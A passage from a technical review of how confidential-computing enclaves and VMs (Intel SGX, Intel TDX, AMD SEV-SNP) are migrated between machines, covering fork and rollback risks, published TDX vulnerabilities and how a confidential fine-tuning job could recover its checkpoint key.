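6. The library on B sets up the key and offsets and confirms receipt, and A's migration enclave deletes its copy.

The order of steps 2 and 3 prevents the fork. If the operator later restarts the enclave on A with an old file, the library gets an error because the file's counter no longer exists. SGX never reuses a deleted counter's identifier, so the operator can't create a replacement with a lower value. The enclave can still migrate back to A, because it gets new counters there. The rollback fails because B's effective counter continues from A's value and no longer matches version 1.

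Alder and colleagues ran each operation 1,000 times. Incrementing a counter took 12.3% longer than with standard SGX functions, the largest overhead for any counter operation, while reading one took no measurable extra time. Sealing was slightly faster because the library already had its key and didn't request one from the processor. A migration took an extra 0.47 seconds on average.

### If the source dies first

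Machine A's migration enclave keeps the package until machine B confirms receipt, so a network fault or a failure on B only delays the move, and the operator can pick another destination. Alder and colleagues do not consider the loss of machine A, but the outcome can be inferred from their design.

If A fails before the move starts, B has no key. The only stored copy of the portable key is sealed to A's chip, so the company has to wait until A comes back, which may never happen if the provider has reclaimed the machine.

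A failure between steps 2 and 4 is worse. The counters have been deleted from the hardware, and the migration enclave has lost the copy of their values it held in memory. Even if A reboots, the library will not run from its latest local file, because that file marks the enclave as migrated. An older file will not work either, because it refers to the deleted counters.

Deleting the counters later would avoid this loss but make the fork possible again. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a migration protocol for enclaves on small connected devices that makes the same choice. The protocol destroys the source enclave before the destination enclave starts to process inputs. Keeping the source until the destination confirms success would allow automatic recovery, but if messages were lost, both enclaves could be active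 for a time. For the fine-tuning job, a brief overlap may do less harm than losing three days of work, provided that the record later shows which copy continued.

### Later designs

A key can survive the loss of machine A if it is kept in separate hardware. *TEEnder* (Guerreiro, Moura and Silva, 2020) uses hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices for storing and using keys, to generate the keys that encrypt and decrypt the enclave's data. Security then doesn't depend on SGX's remote attestation, in which researchers had found weaknesses. Guerreiro and colleagues report faster migration for large enclaves and for many migrations at once.

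Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues (2022), in *CTR*, object that ordinary cloud servers don't come with these modules. Their own design puts the migration key in a "migration key service", which can itself be an enclave:

1. The host interrupts the source enclave, at any point in its execution.
2. The enclave encrypts its state, and the key service holds the key.
3. The source is blocked from resuming before it releases the encrypted state.
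4. A new enclave starts on the destination and attests itself to the key service.
5. The service gives it the key and refuses all later requests.

The two enclaves never have to run at the same time. An operator can save an enclave, restart the machine to install a security update, and restore the enclave on the same machine. But the key service has to run on another machine if it is to survive the loss of machine A.

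Nakatsuka and colleagues tested enclaves of up to 1 GB. At that size, saving the enclave and its host application took 0.95 seconds and restoring them took 2.55 seconds. Creating the new enclave took up most of the restore time. They leave sealed files and hardware counters to the 2018 design.

Of these methods, CTR comes closest to what the fine-tuning job needs, but its rule against forks doesn't suit regular checkpoints. A training job keeps running after it saves a checkpoint, and may do this hundreds of times. CTR blocks the source after a save unless the developer allows it to resume, which Nakatsuka and colleagues acknowledge is a form of forking. A job that needs both regular checkpoints and a single successor has to enforce the single-successor rule when restoring a checkpoint.

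In *ConstMig*, Kumar, Panda and Sarangi aimed to shorten the long pauses when large enclaves move. In their tests, designs that stop an enclave until all its memory has arrived needed about 8 seconds for 1 GB and 160 seconds for 20 GB. ConstMig sends a small part of the state, resumes the enclave on B and copies the rest in the background. If the enclave touches a page that hasn't arrived, SGX would normally supply a page of zeros. A compiler therefore inserts a check before each access to the heap (the enclave's main working memory), and the check fetches any missing page from A. After the migration, these checks slow the program by at most 0.6%.

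Kumar and colleagues cut the pause by 77 to 96% compared with the best earlier system, and their largest test had a working set of 40 GB. But A must stay up until it has sent the last page. Once B has confirmed it holds the key, A can't resume, so a crash on B loses the enclave on both machines. ConstMig doesn't move sealed files, although Kumar and colleagues say the 2018 method could be added.

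### Does developer-bound sealing stop the attacks?

TALOS, a design by Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025), adds a check that the enclave has restarted properly. A trusted migration service on B starts the application and records its memory layout and the system calls it makes while loading its state. B then sends A a keyed hash of this record and a fresh random value from A. A shuts down its own copy only if the hash matches the one it expects. Vasileaidis and colleagues report a total time of about 550 milliseconds, but their average times for the three phases add up to about 807 milliseconds.

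The application passes its state to the migration service by sealing it under a key based on MRSIGNER, the developer's identity. Andrade, Silva and Correia note in *I Can't Escape Myself* that this key is still bound to the chip, so the service on A unseals the state and encrypts it for transfer, and the service on B seals it again under B's own key. Any other enclave on the machine from the same developer can also read the sealed file, whereas the 2018 design gives its package only to the exact same program.

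Chip-bound sealing blocks the rollback attack in its original form, because B can't open the old file from A. It may not stop the fork attack, because A's sealed file still opens on A after the migration. Vasileaidis and colleagues move the counter values as offsets, as in the 2018 design, but they do not describe deleting the old counters. If the operator kept A's last sealed file, its version would still match A's counter.

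The remaining protection is a registry on each machine that records which enclaves are active. The service on A marks the enclave on A as migrated. This works as long as the operator can't restart the service with an older copy of the registry, and the published design doesn't explain how it would protect the registry from this. The 2017 flag had the same weakness. Moving the enclave back from B to A would carry a similar risk, because A's old files, offsets and counters would still match each other.

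An outdated state would probably load through the same system calls as the newest one, so the record of those calls doesn't show which was loaded. Vasileaidis and colleagues claim protection against both attacks, so a later version or the code may close these gaps. Based on the published description, deleting the old counters is the stronger defence.

| Design | Who delivers the key to B | Sealed files and counters | How long A must stay alive |
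|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | The enclave on A | Not moved | Until it has sent the key |
| Alder and colleagues | The migration enclaves | Moved, with old counters deleted | Until the package reaches B |
| Nakatsuka and colleagues | A key service | Left to the 2018 design | Until it has saved the state and handed over the key |
| Kumar and colleagues | The enclave on A | Not moved | Until it has sent the last page |
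| Vasileaidis and colleagues | The migration services, by key exchange | Counter values moved, no deletion described | Until it has sent the state |

### Which assumptions fail for training

None of these studies moved a training job, and four of their assumptions cause trouble for one.

Most of the designs notify the enclave before a move so that it can prepare its state. A cloud provider may give no warning, so a training job has to treat every checkpoint as possibly its last and save a copy of the checkpoint key somewhere safe before writing the first checkpoint.

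They also need the source machine to work at least long enough to send a key. The fine-tuning job can meet this condition by depositing its checkpoint key with an outside service when it starts. Retiring A's counters is harder, because a crashed machine can't delete anything. Whoever approves the restart on B has to make sure that A can't also continue if it comes back.

The designs save only enclave memory, which leaves out the weights and optimizer state on the GPU. To move that data too, the job would first have to copy it into the enclave between two training steps, and B would have to load it onto another GPU. These steps are nearly all the work of an ordinary checkpoint.

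The last difficulty is the checkpoint's size. A checkpoint for the 41-billion-parameter model described earlier takes up about 570 GB, whereas the largest enclave test used 40 GB. That exceeds the 512 GB maximum that Kumar and colleagues give for protected memory on current SGX processors. Sending the checkpoint over their 1 Gbps test network would take about 76 minutes, though data-centre networks are usually much faster. Resuming early, as ConstMig does, would save little time. A normal training step uses every weight and its optimizer values, so B could not finish its first step until almost everything had arrived.

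## How does Intel TDX move a running virtual machine, and what flaws were found?

SGX researchers had to make enclaves copy themselves, because no trusted software on the machine could read an enclave's memory. In TDX, a trusted module on each host can read a VM's memory, encrypt it for another machine, and stop the original VM from running again. The VM doesn't take part in the move and doesn't detect it.

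TDX 1.5 added live migration, according to Kodalapura. Intel (2026) describes the procedure in an April draft of its migration specification. Intel also lists a baselined version from June.

### The helper VM

Suppose a provider wants to move the company's VM from machine A to machine B. The TDX module on A exports the VM's data, and the TDX module on B imports it. The hypervisors on the two machines start the migration and carry the data, but TDX treats them as untrusted and gives them only encrypted data.

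TDX leaves the decision about whether B is an acceptable destination to a confidential helper VM on each machine. Intel calls this helper a migration TD, or MigTD ("TD", for trust domain, is Intel's name for a confidential VM). It does a similar job to AMD's migration agent. Any vendor can write one, and one helper can serve several VMs.

A's host must mark the company's VM as migratable when creating it, and must tell the module which helper belongs to the VM before the module finalizes the VM's measurement. The host can register the helper's identity in advance and start the helper later, when a migration is due. The VM's attestation report reflects the choice of helper, so the company can check that choice before sending any secrets.

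The company has to trust the helper as much as its own VM, because the helper handles the keys that protect the VM's memory in transit.

### From policy check to commit

A migration goes through these steps:

1. B's host creates an empty VM to receive the state, with a new memory-encryption key, and binds a helper to it.
2. The two helpers normally check each other's attestation reports and agree on an encrypted channel. They then compare the platforms with a migration policy, which can set minimum security versions, require certain processor features and specify acceptable helpers.
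3. The helpers exchange session keys for this migration and set the protocol version.
4. A's module exports the VM's immutable state, meaning the settings that became fixed when the module finalized the measurement. These go first because some of them control how the modules transfer the memory.
5. A's host copies the memory to B while the VM keeps running on A.
6. A's host pauses the VM, and the module stops its virtual processors.
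7. A's module exports the remaining state, such as processor registers, and any memory pages that are out of date on B.
8. A's module issues a start token, and B's module accepts it.
9. B's host commits the import, and the VM runs on B.

The host can leave some memory on A until after step 9 and fetch it when the VM needs it. In a cold migration, the VM is suspended throughout. Intel expects this to last longer than normal network timeouts, so the VM may lose its connections, while the pause in a live migration should be short enough to keep them open.

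### Who generates the session keys

Intel's documents have been inconsistent about how the migration keys are generated. The glossary of the April 2026 draft says that the helper on A generates a single key and shares it with the helper on B. The body says that each TDX module generates its own encryption key. A's helper reads the key from A's module and sends it to B's helper, which enters it in B's module as the decryption key. The helpers do the same in the other direction, so a migration uses two keys.

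The glossary is probably out of date. Between the October 2024 and September 2025 editions of the specification, Intel removed a sentence saying that a helper establishes the key (Intel, 2025). Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), who work at Google and had access to the module's source code, also say in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* that the module generates the keys.

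When the module generates the keys, security no longer depends on the helper's random-number generator. But both helpers still have access to the keys, and a malicious or faulty helper could give them to the host. The host already has the encrypted data, so it could then decrypt the VM's whole memory.

### Copying memory that keeps changing

While the VM runs on A, it can change a page that the host has already copied. A's module therefore tracks changes to exported pages and requires the host to export changed pages again. In one method, the module blocks writes to a page before exporting it, so it detects when the VM tries to change the page. The other method relies on a marker that the processor sets when a page changes, so it doesn't need to block writes. Intel had not released this second method as of the April 2026 draft.

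The host can send pages over several parallel streams, so an old copy could arrive after a newer one. To prevent this, the modules divide the copying into epochs and transfer each page at most once per epoch. The next epoch starts with a token from A's module. According to Intel's *TD Migration Application Binary Interface (ABI) Reference* (2026), this token contains the number of data packages the module has exported since the migration began, so B's module can detect missing ones.

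The encryption also authenticates each page's address and access permissions, so the host can't put a genuine page in the wrong place. A's memory key never leaves A, and B's module decrypts the pages and stores them encrypted with B's new memory key.

### The start token prevents two live copies

When A's module issues the start token in step 8, it also stops allowing the VM to run on A. B's module doesn't let the VM run until it has accepted the token and B's host has committed the import. At every stage, at most one machine can run the VM:

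| Stage | Can run on A | Can run on B | How to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying memory | Yes | No | A's host cancels |
| Paused, no start token yet | No | No | A's host cancels and the VM resumes on A |
| Start token issued, import not committed | No | No | B's module issues an abort token, which lets the VM resume on A |
| Import committed | No | Yes | Not possible |

Once B's module issues the abort token, B can never run its copy of the VM, so A can safely resume.

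This protection can cause the company to lose its VM. If B crashes after A has issued the start token, B may lose the keys it needs to issue an abort token, and then neither machine could run the VM. The 2018 SGX design carries a similar risk. If the host leaves memory on A until after the commit, a crash of A would also be serious because B would be missing pages that existed only on A. A training job that uses live migration therefore still needs checkpoints.

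The protection also seems to depend on the helper. The session keys authenticate the start token, so if A's helper gave the same key to two destination machines, both could apparently accept the same token. A company that wants to rule out forks has to check the helper as well as the TDX module.

### What a training job would still have to do

The workload signing key moves to the new machine with the VM's memory, so an outsider would see the same key before and after the move.

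TDX migration can't replace checkpoints, because both machines must be running during the transfer. Intel considered saving a VM to storage and starting it later, when the source might no longer exist, but doesn't support this. Intel says this use has additional security requirements that the specification doesn't address. The June interface specification refers to hibernation as a separate optional feature that uses some of the same data formats. Hibernation normally means saving a computer's memory to disk and resuming on the same computer, so it may not help a job whose machine is gone.

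TDX 2.0 introduces TDX Connect, which lets a confidential VM use a suitable GPU as a trusted device. But the host must detach the GPU before pausing the VM, and only the VM's own memory and processor state are migrated. So, as with the SGX designs, the job would have to save and reload its GPU state much as it does for an ordinary checkpoint. A VM with TDX Connect enabled also can't start on B until all its private memory has arrived there.

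### Migration without a helper VM

In a November draft, Intel (2025) proposes replacing the helper VM with an extension to the TDX module. The extension would check the policy and set up the migration session. The host would enable the feature when it initializes the module, give the module some extra memory and request a session with a new call, TDH.MIG.SETUP. Neither the host nor any VM could communicate with the extension directly.

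This would spare the company from evaluating a helper written by the cloud provider or another vendor, but it would put more of Intel's code in the most sensitive part of the system. The company would still have to check the migration policy, which a provider could make too permissive.

Intel still lists the draft as open for community review, but the June 2026 interface specification already includes the new call and another to cancel the setup. Modules don't have to support these calls, and the host must enable them on modules that do.

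The June specification also includes two calls for changing an existing VM's helper, one for the host to rebind it and one to approve the change. This could let a provider replace a faulty helper without restarting every VM that uses it. It also means that a different helper from the one the company approved at launch may handle the keys in a later migration.

The specification therefore defines an extended record that covers both helpers:

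| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Initial helper | A hash of the helper's identity when the module finalized the VM's measurement |
| Initial security versions | The versions of the processor and TDX module when the host initialized the VM |
| Initial platform model | The processor family and model, and a platform identifier |
| Current helper | A hash of the identity of the helper now bound to the VM |
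| Audit log | Reserved for a hash of a log, currently set to zero |

If the provider uses the new set-up service instead of a helper VM, the helper fields contain a hash of the migration policy.

### What Google's researchers found

TDX 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to the TDX module, mainly for live migration and for running VMs inside a confidential VM. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* describes how Google's security team examined these two features with Intel over five months in 2025. Swidowski and colleagues reviewed the module's interfaces and source code, and built a toolkit to test attacks on a real TDX machine. They also used Google's Gemini model to look for flaws. Standard code-analysis tools found little.

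The reviewers did not examine Intel's helper VM, which handles both session keys, because it "wasn't considered ready". Their results therefore provide no evidence about its security. They also excluded attacks that infer a VM's activity from its memory-access patterns.

They found five vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerability | Severity (out of 10) | Attacker | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | 7.9 | Host receiving a VM | Full access to a migratable VM |
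| CVE-2025-32007 | 4.4 | Host working with a malicious helper | Reading up to 8 KB of the module's memory |
| CVE-2025-27572 | 4.1 | Malicious VM | Leaking the module's memory through processor side effects |
| CVE-2025-32467 | 4.1 | Host | Partial leak of the module's memory through processor side effects |
| CVE-2025-27940 | 4.1 | Host | A similar leak, through the calls that bind a helper |

The researchers reported 35 other weaknesses and possible improvements, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*.

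CVE-2025-30513 is a time-of-check to time-of-use error in step 4 of the migration, when B's module imports the VM's fixed settings. One of these settings determines whether the VM is debuggable. Debugging gives the host access to a VM's memory and processor state, so TDX doesn't allow a migratable VM to be debuggable. B's module checked this when the setting arrived but did not check the complete state again at the end of the import, so a malicious host could change the setting in between.

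Even a careful check of the VM at launch would not have prevented the attack. Kovacs quotes the researchers as saying that a migration can happen at any time, so an attacker could wait until the VM had passed attestation and received its secrets. In the fine-tuning job, the attacker could take the customer records, the checkpoint key and the workload signing key, and use the signing key to forge later entries in the training log. Swidowski and colleagues note that one machine can act as both source and destination, so the provider might not need a second.

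The flaw was in the latest production release at the time of the review. Intel fixed it by adding a state that marks an import as started, during which the module blocks the other way of setting up the VM. All five fixes are in module versions 1.5.24 or 1.5.25 and later, depending on the platform, and in version 2.0.14 and later. Intel sent them to its customers between September and December 2025, before the public disclosure on 10 February 2026. Google found no sign that anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities against its confidential VM customers.

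The fix has to be on the receiving machine. Suppose the company checks that A has a patched module before sending its secrets. If the migration policy accepts older versions, the provider can still move the VM to an unpatched machine and attack it there. The company isn't involved in the migration, so its only protection is a policy that rejects unpatched machines.

### Microsoft's earlier review

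Microsoft and Intel had already reviewed TDX 1.5 together, and Intel announced the review in August 2024. *Compromising confidential VMs and then fixing it*, by Hania and Netzer, reports 21 findings, six of them confirmed vulnerabilities. Intel fixed two of the vulnerabilities, CVE-2023-45745 and CVE-2023-47855, in module version 1.5.05.

The consequences were similar to those of Google's main finding. A host could compromise existing migratable VMs and steal their secrets. Customers also could not tell a valid new VM from one the host had compromised, even though attestation should let them do so.

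Hania and Netzer thought Intel had clearly written the code with security in mind, and they had difficulty finding bugs. Most of the vulnerabilities came from gaps in the threat model, the set of attacks the designers had planned for. After Intel fixed Microsoft's findings, Google's team still found another way to take over a migratable VM. Two joint reviews have each found a serious flaw affecting migratable VMs, so it would be unwise to assume there are no more.

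### What to check in an attestation report

The most useful item is the setting that controls whether the VM is migratable. If it is off, the provider can't move the VM or use CVE-2025-30513 against it. Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to require that it be off until the fix is fully deployed. The company can't enforce this directly because the host chooses the setting, but it can refuse to send its secrets to a VM whose report shows the setting is on. The fine-tuning job loses nothing, because it has to move by checkpoint anyway.

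A company that does want migration has to check the helper too. The module identifies a helper by a hash:

helper hash = SHA-384(measurement, configuration, owner, run-time registers, other settings)

The host can set flags that replace some of these inputs with zero. One excludes the helper's measurement, so the hash no longer depends on the helper's initial code. Others exclude the run-time registers or, where the module supports them, the signer and security version. A provider could use these flags to update its helper without changing the hash, but a matching hash proves little if the flags exclude the important fields. The verifier should therefore check the flags along with the hash.

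The report also contains the security versions of the processor and the TDX module. A verifier should reject versions that lack the February 2026 fixes and check that the migration policy sets the same minimum for any destination. After the disclosure, Intel planned to begin a recovery process that would let verifiers see whether a platform had the updates. Version numbers can only be compared within one type of platform, so the extended record also stores the processor model.

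### Would a new report reveal the move?

The VM doesn't detect a migration, so nothing prompts it to request a new report afterwards. If the company requests one anyway, it will be signed with B's hardware attestation key. Comparing that report with an earlier one from A would show that the machine had changed.

Someone who sees only the new report may learn much less. The VM is still marked as migratable, which shows only that it could have moved. The report reflects the helper on B, which may run the same software as the helper on A.

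The extended record can help detect a move if the machines differ. If the VM started on one processor model and now runs on another, it must have moved. A difference in the TDX module's version is weaker evidence, because a host can update the module while VMs are running. If A and B have the same processor model and security versions, the record may look the same as if the VM had started on B. The record also doesn't list the machines the VM has used or count its moves. The field reserved for an audit log could eventually hold this information, but for now it contains only zeros.

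Requesting reports more often doesn't fully solve the problem, because the provider could move the VM from A to B and back between two requests, and A would sign both reports. A report that marks the VM as non-migratable is stronger evidence because, if the TDX module works correctly, the whole segment ran on the machine that signed the report.

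## How does AMD SEV move a virtual machine and its keys?

AMD has specified two ways to move a confidential VM. In the original SEV and its extension SEV-ES, which also encrypts the VM's processor registers, the source machine's firmware checks that the destination is a genuine AMD platform. In SEV-SNP, a migration agent, itself a confidential VM, is responsible for that check and also supplies the root key of the VM being moved.

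### The first design: firmware checks firmware

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, describe how the original design works. Every SEV processor derives a chip key from a secret stored in its fuses, and AMD certifies that key. The chip key signs a platform key, and the platform key signs a Diffie–Hellman key, which the firmware uses to agree on a secret with another party. In the chain below, each key is certified by the one to its right:

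Diffie–Hellman key → platform key → chip key → AMD signing key → AMD root key

A migration then goes as follows:

1. A's hypervisor collects B's certificates and downloads the one for B's chip key from AMD.
2. A's firmware checks the chain up to AMD's root key.
3. A's firmware uses B's Diffie–Hellman key to compute a shared secret, which neither hypervisor can learn.
4. A's firmware generates two transport keys, one for encryption and one for integrity, and wraps them (encrypts them for B) under keys derived from the shared secret.
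5. A's firmware exports the VM's memory under the transport keys. B's firmware unwraps those keys, decrypts the memory and encrypts it again with a new memory key.

The VM's owner can forbid export or set a minimum interface version for the destination. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, the hypervisor ends the transfer with a command that deletes the VM's encryption context on the source machine. Until then, the hypervisor can cancel the transfer and try another destination.

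### What outdated firmware meant for migration

Buhren and his co-authors ran their own firmware on the security processor of AMD's first EPYC server chips and extracted the private chip keys of three processors. AMD had already released a fix, but a server's owner could reinstall the vulnerable firmware. Changing the firmware also didn't change the chip key, so a stolen key stayed valid for the life of the processor.

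An attacker with one stolen chip key could use it to certify a platform key and a Diffie–Hellman key of their own. A's firmware would accept these as belonging to a genuine destination and wrap the transport keys for the attacker, who could then decrypt the VM's memory. The attacker would need to be able to start a migration on A, and the VM's policy would have to allow migration. The attack would work even if A's firmware were fully patched, and the stolen key could come from any SEV processor. Buhren and colleagues propose this attack but do not report carrying it out.

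Forbidding migration would not have solved the whole problem, because the same stolen key also let a provider pretend to run SEV when the customer first launched the VM. The minimum interface version didn't help either, because manipulated firmware could report any version.

Buhren and colleagues proposed making the chip key depend on the firmware:

first secret = KDF(security processor's OS version, fuse secret)

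second secret = KDF(SEV firmware version, first secret)

chip key = KDF(second secret)

A key stolen from old firmware would then not match the certificate for new firmware. The source firmware would also check that the versions in B's certificate meet a minimum set by the VM's owner.

AMD published the first SEV-SNP specification in April 2020, eight months after the paper by Buhren and colleagues. SEV-SNP's chip key, the VCEK, changes with the firmware version, much as they had suggested. This protects against theft of a VCEK but not of the secret seed it is derived from. Asad and colleagues note that extracting the seed from first-generation SEV-SNP processors made it possible to forge attestation reports. Whoever approves a destination should therefore be wary of any report from those processors, even one that states a recent firmware version.

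### The migration agent

In SEV-SNP, the migration agent checks the destination, which the source firmware used to do. The versioned chip key therefore protects a migration only if the agent checks the version.

The host binds an agent to the VM when it starts launching the VM, if the VM's policy allows it. Each VM can have only one agent, but an agent can serve many VMs. The VM's attestation report contains the agent's report identifier, a random number that the firmware assigns to each running VM. AMD treats the agent as part of what the VM's owner has to trust and says that anyone verifying the VM's report should verify the agent's too. The company would obtain the agent's own report, check its measurement, and compare its identifier with the one in the VM's report.

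### Export, import and absorb

The firmware keeps a "guest context" for each VM, which contains its keys, measurement, policy and message counters. A migration moves this context separately from the memory:

1. A's hypervisor swaps out all the VM's memory. The firmware encrypts the pages under the VM's offline encryption key and records an authentication tag for each. It protects the pages of tags in the same way, until a single root entry covers everything. That entry goes into the guest context.
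2. The agent on A sends an export message. The firmware confirms that this agent belongs to the VM and returns the context over an encrypted channel. The VM can no longer run on A.
3. The agent on A sends the context to the agent on B.
4. B's hypervisor creates an empty context, and B's agent fills it with an import message. B's firmware gives the VM a new report identifier and records B's agent as its agent.
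5. B's hypervisor swaps the memory back in. The firmware checks the tags, so the host can't substitute older pages.

AMD says that the VM's identifier lasts for the lifetime of the VM instance, but in describing the import message, it says that B's firmware generates a new one. An outsider would therefore see different identifiers for the VM, the agent and normally the chip in reports from before and after the move, although the host can replace the chip's identifier with zeros. The measurement and any workload signing key in memory would stay the same.

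A VM can't do useful work while all its memory is swapped out, so AMD defines a faster method in which the VM helps move itself. The VM's owner includes a small program, the initial migration image, which the firmware measures separately at first launch. B's host launches only this program, and B's agent then sends an absorb message containing the exported context. B's firmware accepts the context only if the program's measurement matches the one recorded on A. Meanwhile, the VM on A keeps running so that it can send its memory to B.

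| Method | Who exports the context | Can the VM still run on A? | Main check on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export and import | The agent | No | The context includes a valid root entry for the memory |
| Export and absorb | The agent | Yes, until its own software stops it | The migration image has the recorded measurement |
| Export and absorb without an agent | The VM itself | Yes, until its own software stops it | The migration image has the recorded measurement |

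Both absorb methods rely on software inside the VM to prevent a fork, as did the 2017 SGX design, in which the enclave "self-destroys". AMD's specification is inconsistent about the last method. Its overview rules out exporting a VM that started without an agent, but its message definitions allow such a VM to export itself.

### A sealing key that survives the move

During launch, the agent generates the VM root key (VMRK) and sends it to the firmware, which stores it in the guest context. If the VM seals its checkpoint key under a key derived from the VMRK, it can request the derived key again on B and get the same one. The firmware's other inputs from the context, such as the measurement and the host data, arrive with the VMRK.

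If the VM sealed a file under A's latest firmware version, it may still be unable to open the file on B until B's firmware is updated to that version. When a VM moves without an agent, B also keeps the host data and owner's key from its own launch, so these have to match A's.

The fine-tuning job starts a new VM on B instead of moving the old one, and the new VM gets whatever VMRK its agent supplies. To make the checkpoint readable, the agent would have to keep the VMRK from A, check that the new VM is a legitimate successor, and supply the same key again. AMD's specification doesn't describe this procedure, but it doesn't appear to forbid it.

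Reusing the key would also give up the property that two VM instances never derive the same key from a VMRK. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) treats this property as a security goal and proves it for its model of the agent. A restarted job needs two instances to share a key, so its agent would have to enforce the single-successor rule another way.

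### What AMD leaves to the agent's developer

AMD says the agent enforces the migration policy but doesn't say what the policy should contain. How the agents protect the context on the network is "outside the scope" of the specification. The company would have to examine the agent's code to find out whether the agent rejects outdated firmware.

The agent's code also determines whether forks are possible. None of the import checks that AMD lists would detect that another machine had already imported the same context, so an agent could apparently send one context to both B and C, and both copies would run. It could also keep an old context and restore the VM to an earlier state, if the host had kept the matching memory pages. However, keeping the context would also let the agent try again after a crash on B.

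Paradžik and his co-authors tested a related failure by removing their main model's assumption that the channel between agents never delivers a context twice. They found an attack in which the same encryption key and one-time value protect two different messages, which exposes the key that the VM uses to communicate with the firmware.

Besides copying the VM, a dishonest agent working with the host could decrypt its swapped-out memory, because the context contains the offline encryption key. AMD also warns that the hypervisor must trust the agent not to change a flag in the context that disables the chip key. The listed import checks do not seem to protect the measurement or policy from being changed either.

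### What the formal analysis proved

Paradžik and colleagues wrote a mathematical model of the SEV-SNP interface for Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist in the model. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the network, can launch any number of VMs, and can steal keys from some of them. The researchers assume the cryptography is perfect.

The model covers launch, attestation, key derivation, memory swapping and migration in 43 rules. It allows any number of machines and VMs but at most two migrations per VM. It leaves out firmware updates, the provider key (VLEK) and migrations in which the VM takes part, so the proofs don't cover the absorb messages.

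The later version of the paper by Paradžik and colleagues covers 114 properties, but most of these are sanity checks or steps towards other proofs. They proved 37 of the 42 security properties. Every secrecy and freshness property held, including the rule that the VM and firmware never reuse a one-time value with the same key.

According to one of the secrecy proofs, a sealing key derived from the VMRK stays secret unless the attacker obtains the VMRK, the VM's communication key, its offline encryption key, or either agent's communication key. A checkpoint sealed with that key is therefore exposed if the agent on A or B is compromised.

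The five failures share a cause. A VM encrypts its messages to the firmware under a communication key that moves with it, and the messages don't name a machine. This makes the following sequence possible:

1. The VM on A requests an attestation report.
2. The host holds back the request and migrates the VM to B.
3. The host gives the request to B's firmware, which accepts it and issues a report naming B's chip and firmware version.
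4. The owner concludes that the VM was on B when it made the request, although it was on A.

The same thing can happen with a request for a sealing key, and with the firmware's replies to either type of request. That accounts for four of the failures, and the fifth is the owner's mistaken conclusion in step 4.

The damage is limited because Paradžik and colleagues proved that a genuine VM must have requested the report on some machine. If the fine-tuning job puts the hash of its workload signing key in a report, the report still ties that key to a VM with the stated measurement, but it doesn't establish where the VM was running when it requested the report. For VMs whose policy forbids migration, the stronger property also held.

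Even without delaying messages, a provider could mislead the owner by moving the VM back and forth between reports, as it could with TDX. It could run the VM on a machine with vulnerable firmware and move it to a patched one only when a report was due. The report includes the firmware version at launch, but an import replaces this with the destination's version, so the report wouldn't reveal the earlier machine.

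Nobody has demonstrated these attacks on real hardware. Paradžik and colleagues did not try, because they knew of no open-source hypervisor that could migrate SEV-SNP VMs. They do not claim that deployed systems are affected.

### The proposed fixes and AMD's specification

In the early version of the paper, Paradžik and colleagues promised slight design changes that would let outsiders detect a move to a vulnerable machine. They were more cautious in the later version. They considered giving the VM a new communication key after each migration, which would fix the five failures. But the firmware would have to change the VM's memory during import, and they did not see how to do that without a reboot.

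They instead ask AMD to specify the policy that an agent must enforce, and to warn that the chip identifier and firmware version in a migratable VM's report may not describe the machine where the VM requested it. In their model, the back-and-forth attack disappears if the agent requires the same firmware version on both machines. A real agent could require only that the version never decrease. They also suggest that reports could list the platforms on which a VM may run, which would help an owner who doesn't care which machine is in use.

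Paradžik and colleagues disclosed their findings to AMD but don't mention a reply. They analysed revision 1.55 of the specification, from September 2023. Revision 1.57, from January 2025, repeats the sentence describing the agent's duties and still leaves the policy undefined. The attestation report it defines has no list of permitted platforms.

### What Linux and cloud providers support

KVM, the Linux kernel's hypervisor, has commands for sending and receiving SEV VMs. For SEV-SNP, the kernel documentation lists only commands for launching a VM, and the launch command has no field for a migration agent.

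The abstract of a KVM Forum talk, *SNP Live Migration with guest-memfd and mirror VM* (2024), proposes another approach, in which a helper runs as a "mirror" of the VM, tracks which memory pages change and completes the migration. Gupta's slides, *SNP Live Migration with guest-memfd & mirror VM* (2024), also consider a "shadow" virtual processor and list open challenges.

As of June 2026, KVM, the Linux hypervisor, did not yet transfer all the state that SEV-SNP VMs need for mirroring or for migration within a single host. Patra (2026) proposed a patch to block both operations for these VMs, and moving a VM to another host would be even harder to support.

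Falling back on SEV or SEV-ES is not always possible. In *KVM*, Christopherson (2026) relays a report that recent AMD firmware doesn't support SEV-ES VMs on a host where SEV-SNP is enabled. Google Cloud's live migration covers only some VMs with the original SEV. For now, a training job on SEV-SNP can't rely on an agent to move its VMRK to the next machine, so it needs another way to recover its checkpoint key.

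## How does a restarted job get its checkpoint key back?

When machine B can neither inherit machine A's sealing key nor derive it again, it can recover the checkpoint key through a key-release service. As with chip-bound sealing, the job only has to protect the data key, the small random key that encrypts the checkpoint. The job encrypts ("wraps") the data key under a master key in the service and stores the wrapped key next to the checkpoint. When the job restarts, B sends the service an attestation report. If the report satisfies the company's policy, the service gives B what it needs to recover the data key.

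The master key doesn't depend on the chip in A or B, so the company can lose either machine without losing the checkpoint. But anyone who controls the master key or the policy can read every checkpoint.

### A release, step by step

Trustee is the key-release software of Confidential Containers, an open-source project, and NVIDIA documents its use with confidential GPUs. Ortiz outlines its protocol, and other services work in much the same way:

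1. B's VM generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. B contacts the service, which replies with a fresh random number (a nonce).
3. B obtains an attestation report that covers the nonce and the temporary public key, normally as a hash of both.
4. The service verifies the report's signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement and versions with the policy.
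5. The service issues a signed token that states the result, and B presents this token when it asks for a particular secret.
6. The service encrypts the secret to B's temporary public key, and B decrypts it.

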